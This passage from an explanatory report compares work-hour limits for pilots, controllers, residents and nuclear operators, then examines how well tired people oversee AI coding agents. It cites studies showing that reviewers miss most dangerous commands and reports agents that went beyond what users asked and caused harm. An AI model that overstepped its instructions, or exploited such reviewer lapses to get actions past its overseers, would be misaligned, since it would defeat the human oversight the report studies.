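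Planting fake errors can also change how reviewers work. It makes errors less rare, so reviewers may become more willing to report real ones, and feedback on the results may help them stay vigilant, as it did in experiments. But if reviewers learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they catch real errors. If managers punish only misses, reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting more sound plans, so managers need to count false alarms too.

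### Flexible systems or fixed limits?

Sleep science supports the case for flexible systems. *Fatigue in Aviation* describes criticism that fixed limits vary widely between countries, have little basis in modern research and set a strict cutoff even though risk rises gradually. The railway data show the same gradual rise. A model can also fully account for the time of day, which the American and European limits for pilots do only roughly.

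Fixed limits are harder to manipulate than fatigue scores. An inspector needs only a roster to check them, but checking a fatigue score requires the software, its settings and its assumptions about sleep. The employer often controls all three, and a scheduler under pressure can arrange many shifts so that each barely passes. Where staff are afraid to report fatigue, a small number of reports can also be mistaken for good safety. The Brazilian study cites advice from Australia's aviation regulator that companies should use these models to support decisions about rosters, never as the sole basis for them.

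Even with better science, people would still have to choose the minimum score. Hursh and colleagues called this an economic, operational and safety decision that they could not make from their study. A flexible system therefore also needs a limit that someone outside the company can enforce.

The American rule for pilots is a sensible compromise, because the fixed limits apply until an airline proves that its alternative is as safe. That puts the burden of proof on the party that benefits from longer hours. But the rule favours large organisations, since Delta needed hundreds of surveys and a team of sleep scientists to change one rule about breaks. An employer with a dozen reviewers could not collect that much evidence in a reasonable time, so it would have little basis for claiming that its own system was as safe.

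## Do the limits hold when staff are short and money is at stake?

Hour limits often don't hold when an employer is short of staff or would lose money by following them. American air traffic controllers had 12 hours off before midnight shifts for only a year. India's aviation regulator relaxed new limits for pilots before they took effect, and the FAA left cargo pilots out of its rule because of the cost. Medical residents often break their limits and hide it. Some of these decisions had a reasonable motive, because a limit can leave a post empty when nobody else is available.

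### Controllers' rest before midnight shifts

In April 2024, FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker gave the agency 90 days to raise the rest before a midnight shift from eight hours to 12 (*Statement from FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker*). He also told the FAA's safety oversight service to make sure the agency could check compliance.

The controllers' union supported longer rest but worried about introducing it at once. It warned that the change could leave staffing gaps, and that filling them with mandatory overtime would tire controllers and defeat the purpose, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces Revised Air Traffic Controller Rest Guidelines*. The agreement that July delayed the change until the 2025 schedules. It also limited consecutive overtime assignments, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. For 2026, the FAA and the union cut the required rest before a midnight shift to ten hours.

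The shortage of controllers is the most likely reason for the cut. In 2025, a controller could meet the 12-hour rule by working six hours instead of eight on the shift before. Those two hours are 5% of a 40-hour week, and unless the controller makes them up on another day, someone else has to cover them, possibly on overtime.

A shortage of controllers made it hard for the FAA to give them more rest. In May 2023 the transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, said the agency was short about 3,000 controllers, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA To Require More Rest Time for Air Traffic Controllers*. The agency was assigning mandatory overtime, and many controllers worked six days a week, the most the rules allow. A sixth day adds a fifth to a normal week, so it takes five controllers working six days to replace one missing colleague. Replacing 3,000 this way would take 15,000 controllers, but the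 scientific panel's records for early 2024 covered only 10,363.

The panel also found that 442 shifts in the first ten weeks of 2024 broke the old rule by starting after less than eight hours off. If those 10,363 controllers worked about five shifts a week, they started roughly 500,000 shifts in that time, so fewer than one in 1,000 broke the rule. But in 192 of the 442 cases, the controller had less than four hours off, which leaves almost no time for sleep after travelling home and back.

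### IndiGo and the night-landing limit

India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), introduced stricter limits for pilots in two stages. From July 2025, weekly rest would rise from 36 hours to 48, under a timetable the DGCA gave the Delhi High Court, according to Outlook Business' *DGCA’s Pilot Duty Norms to Take Flight from July 1*. From November, the period counted as night, which starts at midnight, would end at 6 a.m. instead of 5 a.m., and pilots could make only two landings during that period instead of six.

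The DGCA weakened the second stage before it started. In late October it allowed all airlines three night landings for six months, as Vashisht (2025) reported in *DGCA To Ease Pilot Duty Time Rules From November 1*. The Federation of Indian Pilots accused the regulator of "wilful disobedience" of the court's orders, according to Business Standard.

IndiGo, the country's largest airline, could not cope with even the weaker version of the rules. News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026) reported that the airline cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between December 3 and 5, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. IndiGo told the regulator it had needed more crew than expected. According to The Wire, an official inquiry blamed several failures, including "over-optimisation of operations" and inadequate preparation for the rules.

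IndiGo's own figures suggest that it had no spare crew, rather than a huge shortage. According to The Week's *IndiGo says ops to be fully normal by Feb 10* (2025), it needed 2,186 captains in October and 2,280 in February, only 4% more. The comparison is rough because the airline had planned to cut flights from December 8. But Mathrubhumi reports that IndiGo had no reserve crew in December, so even a small increase in the number of crew needed would have caused trouble.

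The DGCA exempted IndiGo from the new night rules until February 10, 2026. The airline could again count night as ending at 5 a.m. and schedule up to six landings. In return, it had to submit a 30-day plan for complying and report every two weeks on hiring and rosters, according to Outlook India's *IndiGo Gets Breathing Room*.

In January the DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees and ordered it to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees tied to reforms. Outlook Business reports that most of the fine was a daily penalty of 3 million rupees for 68 days of breaking the new limits. December 5 to February 10 is also 68 days, counting both dates, so the regulator seems to have charged IndiGo for the period of its exemption. The total fine came to about 740 rupees per affected passenger, which is unlikely to make an airline hire spare pilots if they cost more than that.

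The exemption did end on February 10. By then IndiGo had 2,400 captains, 120 more than it needed, according to Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude*. The relaxation for all airlines has lasted much longer:

| Rule | Period | Most night landings |
|---|---|---|
| Old limit | before November 2025 | 6 |
| New limit as planned | from November 2025 | 2 |
| Relaxation for all airlines | November 2025 to March 2027 | 3 |
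| IndiGo's exemption | December 2025 to February 10, 2026 | 6 |

In October 2026 the DGCA extended the general relaxation for the third time, as Sam reported in *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027*. The third landing must fall within certain hours, and the pilot must then rest for twice as long as the duty lasted. An official indicated that the DGCA would grant no more exemptions after March 31, 2027. If it keeps to that, the relaxation, initially set for six months, will have lasted 17 months.

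The DGCA also withdrew a rule that had stopped airlines from counting leave as weekly rest. A pilot who takes two days of leave can now get two days off that week instead of four. The pilot still has 48 hours free, but may not get much rest if the leave was to care for a sick relative. The regulator told the Delhi High Court that airlines had complained about pilots combining leave with their weekly days off. The judges asked why the withdrawal had no end date, according to The Tribune's *Delhi HC questions DGCA's indefinite rollback of fatigue norm*. In October 2026, pilots' groups were still asking for the weekly rest provisions to be restored, Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reported.

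The DGCA relaxed its limits again when conflict in West Asia forced airlines onto longer routes. Until April 30, 2026, two pilots could fly for 11.5 hours instead of ten on some long-haul flights, according to National Herald's *DGCA eases pilot duty time limits for long-haul flights amid airspace disruptions*. In the United States, two pilots can fly for nine hours at most.

In a September letter, the pilots' federation complained that temporary exemptions had become "prolonged operational practices" (The New Indian Express, *Pilots’ body urges DGCA to strictly enforce flight duty hours*, 2026). The federation mentioned at least six pilots who had died on duty or in work-related activities since November 2023, but acknowledged that no official investigation had linked the deaths to fatigue, so they are not evidence that the exemptions caused harm.

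The airlines argue that the full rules could require about 25% more pilots while fuel is expensive and recruitment has slowed. IndiGo's surplus in February does not disprove this, because the airline could still use the third landing. The pilots' federation wants the DGCA to publish the staffing figures and a safety assessment before it grants any extension, according to Free Press Journal's *Pilots' Body Opposes DGCA Flight Duty Norms Extension Till March*. This is fair because the case for a waiver depends on how many pilots each airline has and how hard it has tried to hire more.

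### Why the US rule leaves out cargo pilots

American cargo pilots often fly at night, but Part 117 is optional for cargo-only flights. The FAA estimated that extending the rule to those flights would cost about $452 million and bring benefits of about $3 million, or $10 million in its high case (Federal Register, 2014).

This was the FAA's second calculation. The Independent Pilots Association, which represents pilots at UPS, sued in December 2011. While preparing its defence, the FAA found errors in its cost estimate and asked the court to wait for a corrected version. The correction did not change the FAA's decision.

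The Independent Pilots Association argued that the FAA should not have weighed costs. Congress had told the agency to base its limits on "the best available scientific information" and listed 12 factors to consider, none of which was cost. The association's president, Robert Travis, objected to tackling fatigue "only if the price-is-right", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012). But Congress had also let the FAA consider any other matter it thought appropriate. In *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), the D.C. Circuit found it reasonable for the agency to include cost.

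The ruling settled a point of law and did not address whether cargo pilots are less tired than passenger pilots. The estimate of benefits was probably low largely because a cargo aircraft carries only a few people, so preventing a crash saves fewer lives on board. The same method could leave people who review AI plans without protection if the harm from a missed error is rare or hard to price.

The cargo airlines also objected on safety grounds. The Cargo Airline Association (2011) told the White House that the FAA's rule would "degrade, not enhance, safety". It proposed its own version, which it said would give crews much more rest and shorter duty days than the existing rules.

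In a statement from Rep. Garamendi's office, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association says that cargo flying has a higher accident rate and often involves difficult night schedules. The Allied Pilots Association cites a cargo crash that investigators blamed partly on fatigue, in which the cockpit recorder picked up the crew discussing how tired they were. This is a good reason to worry about cargo crews, but it doesn't show how many accidents Part 117 would prevent. Cargo flying may have more accidents for reasons other than fatigue, and Part 117 also allows some very tiring night duties.

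Cargo crews remain under the older rules. The *Safe Skies Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which follows a similar bill from 2023, would end their exemption. It went to a House committee on February 12, and in July Meek (2026), president of the Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations, was still asking Congress to advance it.

### Residents who under-report their hours

An inspector can count controllers' shifts from work records, but residents often report their own hours. Researchers including Landrigan and Ayas surveyed interns across the United States every month in 2003–4, the first year of the 80-hour limit. Inside Higher Ed reported that 43% had averaged more than 80 hours a week over at least one four-week period that year. In a survey by the ACGME, only 3.3% of interns said they had exceeded the limit.

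The surveys probably covered different lengths of time, so the gap is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks. The ACGME's figure seems to cover a single four-week period. If a different 3.3% of interns had exceeded the limit in each of a year's 13 such periods, the total would also be 43%. Some interns must have exceeded it in more than one period, which would lower the total, so the surveys probably do conflict, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

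Residents' own admissions are better evidence of under-reporting. In *General surgery residents' views on work hours regulations*, a 2009 survey, 25% of 965 residents said they under-reported their hours, and 16% said they had been told to report inaccurately. Only 13% of those eligible replied, so the true rates could be quite different. In *Work hour restrictions as an ethical dilemma for residents*, 49% of the paediatric, internal medicine and surgical residents who replied at one institution admitted under-reporting.

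In another survey (KevinMD, 2017), more than 70% of residents said they had worked over their hours at least once without reporting it. Of these, 60% said they went over in an average week, or about 42% of all respondents.

Residents have strong reasons not to report breaches. A programme that breaks the limits can lose its accreditation, which its residents need to qualify as specialists, so residents who report honestly could damage their own careers. They may also feel guilty about leaving, or worry that they will look less committed than their colleagues. In the single-institution survey, concern for patients was the strongest influence on the hours that residents worked and reported.

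The risk of punishment was small in the early years. By the end of May 2004, the ACGME had reviewed 1,753 programmes under the new limits and cited 84 of them, about 5%, according to American Medical News (2004). But residents who under-report their hours may be thinking of the worst outcome, even if it is unlikely. Harsher penalties for programmes could then lead residents to report less honestly, unless the ACGME also had records that residents and their supervisors could not alter.

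Averaging hours over four weeks adds to the temptation to under-report them. Suppose a resident works 100 hours in each of the first two weeks. The programme has not yet broken the 80-hour limit, because two 60-hour weeks would bring the average down to 80. If a colleague then falls ill in the fourth week, the programme must find a replacement, leave the shift uncovered or break the limit. Leaving the extra hours out of the report is easier than any of these. A lighter fortnight also cannot undo any errors the resident made in the first two weeks, which were the most tiring.

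Under-reporting of hours also weakens research on hour limits. *Surgical Resident Duty Hours*, a letter about the FIRST trial of flexible hours for surgeons, warns that under-reporting may be a significant source of bias. If residents under the standard limits secretly worked as long as those with flexible hours, patient outcomes in the two groups would differ little even if long hours harmed patients.

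### When a limit leaves a post empty

One serious objection to strict limits is that they can reduce safety. Suppose a control tower needs one controller at all times, which means 21 eight-hour shifts a week. Four controllers can cover these with five or six shifts each. If one leaves, the other three can work only six shifts each, because each must have a day off every week. That leaves three shifts uncovered, so the manager must lengthen the controllers' shifts, bring in someone from elsewhere or close the tower for those three shifts.

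Stricter rest rules without more staff could leave more shifts short-handed, and a tired controller may be safer than none. The Lexington controller was already working alone on a night when FAA guidance called for two. Where the work can't stop, a limit can also overload the people who remain, as happened in the children's intensive care units that shortened residents' shifts.

The alternative is to reduce the work along with the hours. The FAA limited flights in New York and Florida because it was short of controllers, and IndiGo cut its schedule. These measures cost money and inconvenienced passengers, but the remaining staff did not have to cover every gap. An organisation that uses AI systems can often do the same more cheaply because, unlike an aircraft in the air or a patient in intensive care, a plan can usually wait until morning if nobody is rested enough to review it.

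## What is known about tiredness in people who check the work of AI systems?

People who check the work of AI systems miss many errors even when they have just started. In the largest experiment, they missed more after reviewing many requests. Fatigue could explain this, but so could habit, trust in the AI or requests that are hard to judge. Most of the evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and run commands.

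### One dangerous command among many requests

A coding agent often stops to show a permission prompt, which is a request to approve a single action such as deleting a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with these prompts by Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

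Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated checker in which an AI model judges each action before it runs. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well at any point in a session. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
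|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

A tester and the checker together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the checker alone. If two testers each independently approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, both would approve 74.7%, so at least one would stop about 25%, compared with 13.6% for a single tester. Matching the checker would take about 15 testers. In practice, testers would often miss the same commands, because a command that looks routine to one person often looks routine to another, and two people on the same night shift get tired together.

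The decline during a session accounts for only a small part of the dangerous commands that testers approved. Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and would have stopped about 17% if they had all done as well as those who saw the command early. Breaks that prevented the whole decline would still have left more than four in five approved.

It is also unclear how much of the decline was due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, not from the same people when fresh and when tired. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The number of prompts also rose with time on task, and even a rested person could learn from 50 harmless requests in a row to approve the next one. Anthropic reports nothing about the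 testers' sleep or how long they had already worked that day.

The testers had less at stake than programmers on real projects because a mistake could not damage anything they owned. That could have made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This suggests that manual approval is weak for real users as well as paid testers, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

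Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which its checker did somewhat worse, missing 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

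Both posts still advise people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves, despite a 13.6% success rate. Someone who knows the system and would have to repair the damage may do much better than a paid tester, though the experiment doesn't show how much better.

### Do people read plans more closely than prompts?

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. If so, judging plan review by the results for prompts would make it look worse than it is.

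The two rates can't establish this, because a rejection rate doesn't measure how often users miss a problem. If 39% of plans need changes and users reject exactly those, they miss nothing. If 60% need changes and users reject 39% of all plans, all of them rightly, they miss about a third of the flawed ones. Plans also give people more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because they dislike its approach, or because it made them realise they had left something out of their instructions. Neither reason shows that the user would notice one harmful step in a plan that otherwise looked right.

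The 3% figure has a similar problem, since most prompts are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It also leaves out people who avoid prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents gives better evidence for a real difference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Planning had the lowest share, with only 34% giving agents a high degree of independence. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference was not significant.

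The same person can read code carefully and still approve an agent's commands without close review. General tiredness doesn't explain this well, because it should affect both. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems also did so more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. These results are self-reported, and those who use agents most may hear about more incidents and see more prompts. Wu and colleagues still found the link between awareness and approval after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

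The prompts may be part of the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt typically shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Even a well-rested reviewer has difficulty judging such a request. Of 290 reports in that study, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

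A plan normally explains what the agent intends to do and why, so it is probably easier to judge than a bare command. But it takes longer to read, so the reviewer's attention has more time to lapse. Nobody has compared how often people stop the same dangerous step when it appears in a plan and when it appears in a prompt.

### Flaws that pass the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a flaw that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Supervising these tasks resembles plan review more closely than approving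 single commands does, because participants had to compare a complete piece of work with what they had asked for.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which flaws the researchers chose. The rate rose with experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference.

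Most participants who missed a flaw had tried to check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Silent flaws | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed one of the other two flaws through a general check and the other by editing the code directly. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, the participant had evidence of the flaw but did not understand what it meant.

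Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence barely fell in the second half of the session, even though the researchers had shown them their results from the first half. People who are short of sleep also fail to notice their own decline, but these results suggest that reviewers can be overconfident without being short of sleep.

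Seeing a visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent flaws before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the brief effect is real, planting an obvious error in a reviewer's queue might improve attention to the next item but do little for the rest of the shift.

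The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Neither device reliably indicated who was reviewing well. On average, participants' eyes came to rest less often per minute when they fixed a flaw than when they missed it, but this pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one flaw and missed another. The heart and breathing measures did not differ between fixed and missed flaws.

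Some of the signals would even have misled a supervisor. Physical arousal declined over the session, which might look like growing fatigue, but the share of flaws that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Participants also spent more of their time without typing on tasks where they fixed the flaw (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%), so software that treats pauses in typing as inattention could flag the people who are thinking hardest.

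The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they recognised a flaw and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code. A very fast approval may be a useful warning sign, but a slow one doesn't prove that the reviewer read the work properly.

Dissanayake and colleagues did not set out to study tiredness. The improvement in the second half shows that learning outweighed any fatigue over six tasks. A reviewer who has done the job for months has less left to learn and works much longer sessions.

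### What workers say about overseeing AI

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, March 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. Oversight was the most tiring kind of AI use in the survey. Workers who used AI to automate routine tasks reported less burnout, but not necessarily less mental fatigue.

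Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) also reported that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Those users reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to The Jerusalem Post.

All of these are correlations between people's own reports. Someone who answers yes has noticed being tired and decided that AI was the cause. Jobs that require a lot of oversight may be more demanding in other ways. A person who is already exhausted may also find oversight harder and remember more mistakes, and nobody counted the actual errors. The survey also covers much more than safety-critical review. Marketing staff reported this kind of fatigue most often, at 26%, compared with 18% of software developers. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading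 text from a chatbot as an example of work that needs a high level of oversight.

Overall workload is a poor guide to the strain of reviewing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code that they had not written. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the mental load of reading code, regardless of the length of the code or the reader's experience. The proposed reason is that readers had to compare the code with the AI's account of it as well as understand it. When AI cuts the hours a task takes, employers can't assume that the remaining hours are only as tiring as before.

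### Models of a reviewer who tires

If each review uses up some attention, asking a person to approve more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this idea with a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

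C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews in which they catch everything. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automated guard gave each one a risk score. Actions that scored below a cutoff went ahead, and the rest went to the reviewer. Turan varied the cutoff to find the safest share of actions to send to the reviewer.

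| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to a person was always worse than sending about two thirds. The guard let some dangerous actions through, but fewer than an overloaded reviewer would have missed. Even the best setting let through many dangerous actions, which Turan attributes to a weak guard and a hard set of cases.

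Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. The model includes the number of items reviewed but not time, breaks or sleep, so it represents only fatigue from the volume of work. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

Turan wrote in June 2026 that, as far as Turan knew, a study with real reviewers would give the first measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. Anthropic's August figures of 17% and 5% are a rough first attempt at such a curve. They match the direction of the model's decline, but two points from different groups of testers can't show its shape.

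A related line of research, called learning to defer, trains software to decide whether an AI system or a person should judge each case. Most earlier versions assumed that the person's accuracy never changes. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that accuracy rises while the person warms up and then falls. Over a session of 200 cases, one of their example curves starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% at the tenth case, drops to 85% by the 75th and ends near 70%. The software learns to send the person fewer cases as the count rises. On four sets of images, it was one to three percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over different ways of dividing the work.

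The people in these tests were simulated too. The only human data came from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Zhang and colleagues applied that decline to a simulated expert who classified images of colon tissue, and their method still did best. But the much larger English screening trial found no significant fall in cancer detection as readers checked mammograms from as many as 200 women, so the 1997 curve may be a poor guide even to mammography. The model also leaves out recovery within a session and has the expert start every session fresh, so it can't represent the benefit of breaks or the build-up of sleep debt.

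*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes software that learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session, instead of assuming a particular curve in advance. The software can also use the person's recent results if someone has checked them. In data from people who labelled simple pictures, the researchers found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. They selected these nine because of the decline, so the example shows that such declines can happen but not how common they are.

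The researchers replayed real answers from three labellers. Overall accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with software that ignored time, though the last gain could be due to chance. This is better evidence than a test on a purely simulated reviewer because the answers were real, but each labeller had given only 200.

In the simulated version of this test, most of the gain came from knowing when a person's performance usually declines. Removing all information about recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. A timetable may therefore work almost as well as constant monitoring when someone's performance follows a regular pattern. Monitoring helped more when the person departed from their usual pattern, as a reviewer might after an unexpectedly bad night's sleep.

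Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist whose accuracy fell each day of a working week and partly recovered after a midday break, with smaller recoveries as the week went on. They took this pattern from a study of radiology residents but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. They say their system needs validation with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

These methods would also be difficult to apply to plan review because the software gives more of the decisions to the AI as the person tires. That makes sense for classifying images if the AI is reasonably accurate. In plan review, the person is there to check an AI system, so the same policy would reduce human review when the reviewer was most tired and leave those decisions to another automated checker.

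### Sleep and shift length

No study seems to have varied sleep or shift length among people who review AI systems' plans. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says tiredness can weaken an overseer's self-control and grasp of the situation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that designers prevent fatigue from tedious oversight. Both rely on theory and earlier research on automation, and neither measured tired reviewers.

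Without such a study, it is hard to tell fatigue from automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. A reviewer who has seen an agent succeed 50 times can reasonably expect it to succeed again, and may stop looking closely even when fully awake. A tired reviewer may approve the same bad plan because their attention lapses. Sleep would help the second reviewer but not the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that overseeing automated work can gradually erode the skills needed to judge it. Time off would not restore those skills either.

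Researchers have to estimate the effect of sleep loss on plan review from laboratory tests of attention and studies of other jobs. These give good reason to expect a tired reviewer to miss more dangerous commands, but they don't show how many more. If a rested reviewer stops 17% of dangerous commands, nobody knows whether the same person would stop 15% or 5% after a night without sleep.

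## Should people who approve AI plans have hour limits, and of what kind?

People who approve AI plans in shifts around the clock should have minimum rest periods and limits on night work, because lost sleep weakens their attention and they can't tell how much. The case for these rules is weaker for someone who reviews one large plan during office hours. Limits on the number of decisions may matter just as much, but little evidence supports any particular number.

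### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. *Article 14* (European Commission, text as of July 2026) requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not mention fatigue, working hours or rest.

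Knowing about a risk is a weak safeguard on its own, since developers who knew of problems with coding agents seemed no more careful about approving the agents' actions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". A regulator could argue that support includes enough rest and colleagues, but the article also preserves organisations' freedom to organise their own resources. It leaves other laws in place, including the EU's 48-hour limit on the average working week, though a weekly average does not stop a person from approving a plan at the end of a very long day.

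The Act does set one staffing minimum, for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Guidelines on the duties of developers and users are to follow, and could define what "necessary support" means for someone on a night shift.

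The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists healthy working hours and enough time for review among the conditions for effective oversight. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether operators have a maximum workload per shift, whether they are free of other tasks while overseeing, and whether they must take "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. The checklist also recommends rotating people between tasks.

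The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and contains no limits on workload or hours. An institution could tick the box for having a maximum workload whether that maximum was 50 or 5,000 decisions a shift.

### How the United States limits hours at nuclear plants

Operators in a nuclear control room supervise machines for a living. For most of a shift the plant runs normally, and they have to notice when it doesn't. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits their hours, along with those of some maintenance and security staff. eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* gives these limits as of July 2026:

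| What the rule covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Work in any 24 hours | 16 hours |
| Work in any 48 hours | 26 hours |
| Work in any 7 days | 72 hours |
| Break between work periods | 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days |
| Average week, over up to six weeks | 54 hours, or a minimum number of days off |

For operators on 12-hour shifts, the alternative to the 54-hour average allows almost the same weekly hours. It requires an average of 2.5 days off a week, which leaves 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours.

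The daily limit is looser than those for air traffic controllers and most airline pilots. An operator could work from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., return at 8 a.m. the next day and work until 6 p.m. Someone who got up at 5 a.m. for the first shift would have been awake for 17 hours by its end, about when the volunteers' performance in the alcohol comparison fell to the level seen at 0.05% blood alcohol. The limits are no lower at night, although plants must schedule shifts so that their length, frequency and order do not impair people.

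During the first 60 days of a reactor shutdown, the NRC requires only three days off in every 15 for operators working on it, which allows about 67 hours a week on 12-hour shifts. The NRC's limits also do not apply during a declared plant emergency, according to the eCFR. An organisation whose AI agent was causing damage would probably want the same exception, even though a missed error could do the most harm at that point.

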